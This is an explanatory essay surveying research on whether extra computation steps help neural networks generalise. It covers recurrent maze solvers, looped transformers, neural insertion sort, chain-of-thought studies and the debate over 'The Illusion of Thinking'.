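A 13-by-13 maze is only slightly larger than the training mazes. Running these networks for much longer made their answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) and made two changes to prevent it.

In the earlier design, the network receives the maze once, and each repetition works only from the previous one's output. Small errors can build up until the information about the maze is lost. Bansal and colleagues fed the original maze back in at every repetition.

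They also changed the training. The network first ran for a random number of repetitions, and its unfinished answer became a new starting point. Training then adjusted the parameters so that a random number of further repetitions would lead to the solution. An operation that is useful only at the fifth repetition, for example, doesn't work here, because the fifth repetition can fall anywhere in the process.

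Training still used 9-by-9 mazes and at most 30 repetitions. Networks with both changes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Those with the maze fed back in but the original training solved 83%, and every version without the maze fed back in failed. On the parity task, networks with both changes correctly solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 repetitions, while the earlier design solved none.

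The team then tried 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares. With 2,000 repetitions, equivalent to about 10,000 layers, the network solved 74 of them and got a single pixel wrong in 20 of the others. These images are 408 pixels wide. If each layer combines a pixel only with its immediate neighbours, the 30 repetitions used in training, or about 150 layers, can't carry information from one side to the other. Thirty repetitions therefore couldn't be enough for every maze of this size, whatever the network's parameters.

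Extra steps were also safe to add, because the network tended to reach the solution and stay there. When Bansal and colleagues replaced its internal signals with those from a different maze, it returned to the correct route for the maze it was given as input.

Testing only on moderately harder problems can be misleading. Bansal and colleagues tried another training method that gave more weight to errors at later repetitions, to discourage long computations. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes, which are almost four times as wide as the training mazes, but none of the 59-by-59 ones.

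The gains were much smaller on chess puzzles. Networks trained on easy puzzles had to find the best move in harder ones, and the two changes raised accuracy by about 4%. Harder puzzles use the same board, and no known local rule finds the best move when repeated enough times.

### Looped Transformers

Transformers can also repeat their layers, and those that do are called looped transformers. An early example, the Universal Transformer, adjusts the number of repetitions to each input. Bansal and colleagues note that the studies introducing networks of this kind tested them only on data similar to their training data.

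Some later results come from out-of-distribution tests. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Transformers chained unfamiliar facts better when their layers shared parameters, though that benefit probably came from reusing stored facts rather than from having more steps.

### How much of the algorithm must be built in?

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied how much help a repeating network needs to learn insertion sort. This familiar algorithm takes each number in turn and moves it left until the number before it is no larger. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps places with 6 and then with 4, and stops there because 2 is smaller than 3.

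The researchers began with a standard network that repeats the same operation and learns from a record of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Training improved its final answers but had little effect on its predictions of those steps. When they read an answer from the network's internal signals after only four steps, the list was correctly sorted for 32 of 64 test inputs, although the recorded algorithm needed 14 or 15 steps.

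Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this a shortcut. It is also shallow, since the network reached the answer in fewer steps than the algorithm it was supposed to follow. But taking fewer steps isn't a fault in itself, and they tested the network only on lists of 16 numbers, so the test doesn't show whether its method fails on longer ones.

They then designed a network that stays much closer to insertion sort:

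- The numbers form a chain and can move only one place per step.
- The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn which of two numbers is larger.
- Each position has one of six labels, such as "the number being inserted". After every step, the network has to reduce its internal signals to these labels.
- Training supplies the correct labels and numbers for every step.

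Even with all this, the network sorted no lists correctly, including lists of the length it was trained on. It had trouble when one number reached its place and the next had to start moving, because that information has to reach positions elsewhere in the chain. One component of the network could pass it on, but didn't learn to do so until the researchers trained that component directly to signal when an insertion was complete. After that, a network trained on lists of 16 numbers correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

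The two versions had the same architecture and could take the same number of steps, so a shortage of steps can't explain why one of them failed. The perfect scores on long lists are also weak evidence of what a network could discover by itself, because the researchers had supplied most of the algorithm. They acknowledge that the design works only for insertion sort.

### Why writing out steps adds computation

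A language model can take more steps without any change to its layers by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If a 12-layer model writes 100 tokens before its answer, information can pass through as many as 1,200 layers in sequence instead of 12.

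For parity, the model could work through the string bit by bit in writing, so no single pass has to process the whole string. This avoids the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute. But the extra passes help only if the model writes useful intermediate results, and it must learn which ones to write from its training.

### Reasoning steps on unfamiliar tasks

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested what happens when a problem differs from those in training. They trained small language models from scratch so they would know everything in the training data. The tasks combined two operations on short strings of letters, which we can call "shift" and "rotate". Shift moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Rotate moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The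 models learned to write the result of the first operation before giving the answer.

The models got the full chain right every time on combinations from training, but 0.01% of the time on a new combination of familiar operations. The table reports the written step and the final answer separately.

| Combinations in training | Test combination | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
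| shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the answers are right but the reasoning is wrong. The models wrote the steps in the order they had learned, but the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

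The training data help explain the first two rows. In the first, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift, so a model could ignore the name of the second operation in those examples without making mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that the models followed the most similar combination from training. As with the stars and moons, the data fit more than one rule, and extra steps don't remove the ambiguity.

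The models also scored 0% when the test included an operation missing from training. This is weaker evidence against step-by-step reasoning, because no learner trained only on shifts could work out how to rotate.

Showing the models the new combination in about 15 of every 100,000 fine-tuning examples fixed much of the problem. They quickly learned to handle the combination, so they already had enough steps to carry out the operations.

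Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters until the reasoning was the usual length, and models trained on problems with a given number of operations failed when that number changed. Results were similar in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and in two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the same tasks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning works only on problems close to the training data, and support this with a theorem. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss on one example, and let $\Delta$ measure how far the test source differs from the training source, from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

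$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The theorem puts an upper bound on the test loss, so it guarantees good results when $\Delta$ is small but doesn't predict failure when $\Delta$ is large. If no test input could have occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it doesn't restrict the loss at all. For example, $\Delta$ was 1 when Bansal and colleagues tested their networks on mazes of 59 by 59 squares, because all the training mazes were smaller, yet the networks solved 97% of the test mazes.

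### Showing the model less of its own reasoning

A written chain of thought also gives a model more text in which to find shortcuts. Yang and colleagues tested this with calculations that keep only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

They trained the same six-layer Transformer in two ways on the same worked calculations. In the standard version, the model saw everything written so far. In the recursive version, it started each subproblem with an empty context, and only the answer returned to the calculation that needed it. Both versions were nearly perfect on held-out calculations of the lengths seen in training, up to 595 tokens.

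| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The standard model's accuracy at twice the training length was close to that of guessing among the ten possible answers. Both it and the recursive model wrote out intermediate steps, so the difference between them came from the information available to each while writing those steps.

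The recursive model didn't learn to handle text of any length, though. A long calculation consists of many short subproblems, and most were no longer than the ones in training. The model's accuracy fell in the last row because some subproblems were longer than any it had seen. The training data also showed it how to divide up each calculation, and someone would have to work out separately how to divide up other tasks.

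Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data to find out what the standard model had learned. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. The standard model scored 7.0% on the test and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model scored 87.3%. The researchers had chosen shortcuts visible only to the standard model, which gave the recursive model an advantage. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write out all the steps and then copy its answer from the wrong place.

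In another experiment, the standard model scored 99.7% on data like its training set and the recursive model scored 90.3%. After the researchers broke the shortcut, the standard model fell to 0.3% and the recursive model to 86.0%.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

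The team let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 use up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. They compared each model with a version that didn't reason at length, giving both the same total number of tokens, so the version without long reasoning could make more attempts. That version did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning version did better on medium ones. This is good evidence that sequential steps can help, because many short attempts using the same amount of computation didn't do as well.

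On large enough puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero for every model. The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, but then reasoned less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, even though most were well below their token limits and could have taken more steps.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for two of the puzzles in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve. If the models had failed because finding a method took too many steps, this should have helped. Instead, the models seem to have had trouble carrying out a long procedure without mistakes.

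### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests. One objection is that the models had to list every move, which Lawsen estimates takes about ten tokens per move. The last column of the table adds a simple calculation of how often a solver would finish without an error if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

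| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

A list for 15 disks wouldn't fit within 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, which Lawsen accepts was far below the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short on purpose, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

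Another explanation, given in the last column, is that rare mistakes add up, as they can in long multiplication. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate wouldn't make the first mistake come sooner in the longer puzzle.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list the moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, he ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook example that the models could have reproduced from memory. His test shows that they could state the general rule, while Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether they could carry it out.

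A more serious objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, gives the condition for a solution. If the boat holds $k$ people, $N$ pairs can cross only if $k$ is at least 4 or $N$ is at most $2k-1$. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and the models' zero scores on those puzzles are not evidence of poor reasoning.

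The impossible River Crossing puzzles don't explain the failures on smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four. Yet it was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, while other puzzles require searching among many possibilities. Both explanations may be right, and the experiment can't separate them because the familiar puzzle is also the one with the simple rule.

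These models date from early 2025. Later reasoning models have done far better on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so current models probably don't fail at the same problem sizes.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also do harm. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. This wastes computation and could lead the model to abandon a right answer.

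In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer. Some were simple counting questions with distracting details, and others asked for predictions from data with misleading features. They found that longer reasoning could make models rely more on these details and features.

This is hard to explain if models use shortcuts because they lack steps. Counting a few objects takes very little computation, so a model that gets it wrong after a long chain of thought had more than enough steps. A longer text may give an irrelevant detail more opportunities to enter the calculation, and later steps then build on it. Gema and colleagues chose tasks that might reveal this kind of harm, so their results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

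### Where extra steps help

The clearest gains came on tasks such as mazes and running parity, which a network can solve at any size by applying a small rule enough times. The network still had to learn a version of the rule that kept working when repeated. To achieve this, Bansal and colleagues had to give the network the original maze at each step and train it to continue from unfinished answers. Yang and colleagues had to hide irrelevant parts of the calculation, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to supervise the signal that ended each insertion.

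Recognising a cow or a diseased lung is different because there is no known rule that a network could repeat until it reached the answer. A network that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them can keep doing so however many steps it takes. The results on reasoning models suggest that the same is true of some written questions. More steps let a model apply its method for longer, but if the method gives weight to an irrelevant detail, they can also compound the mistake.
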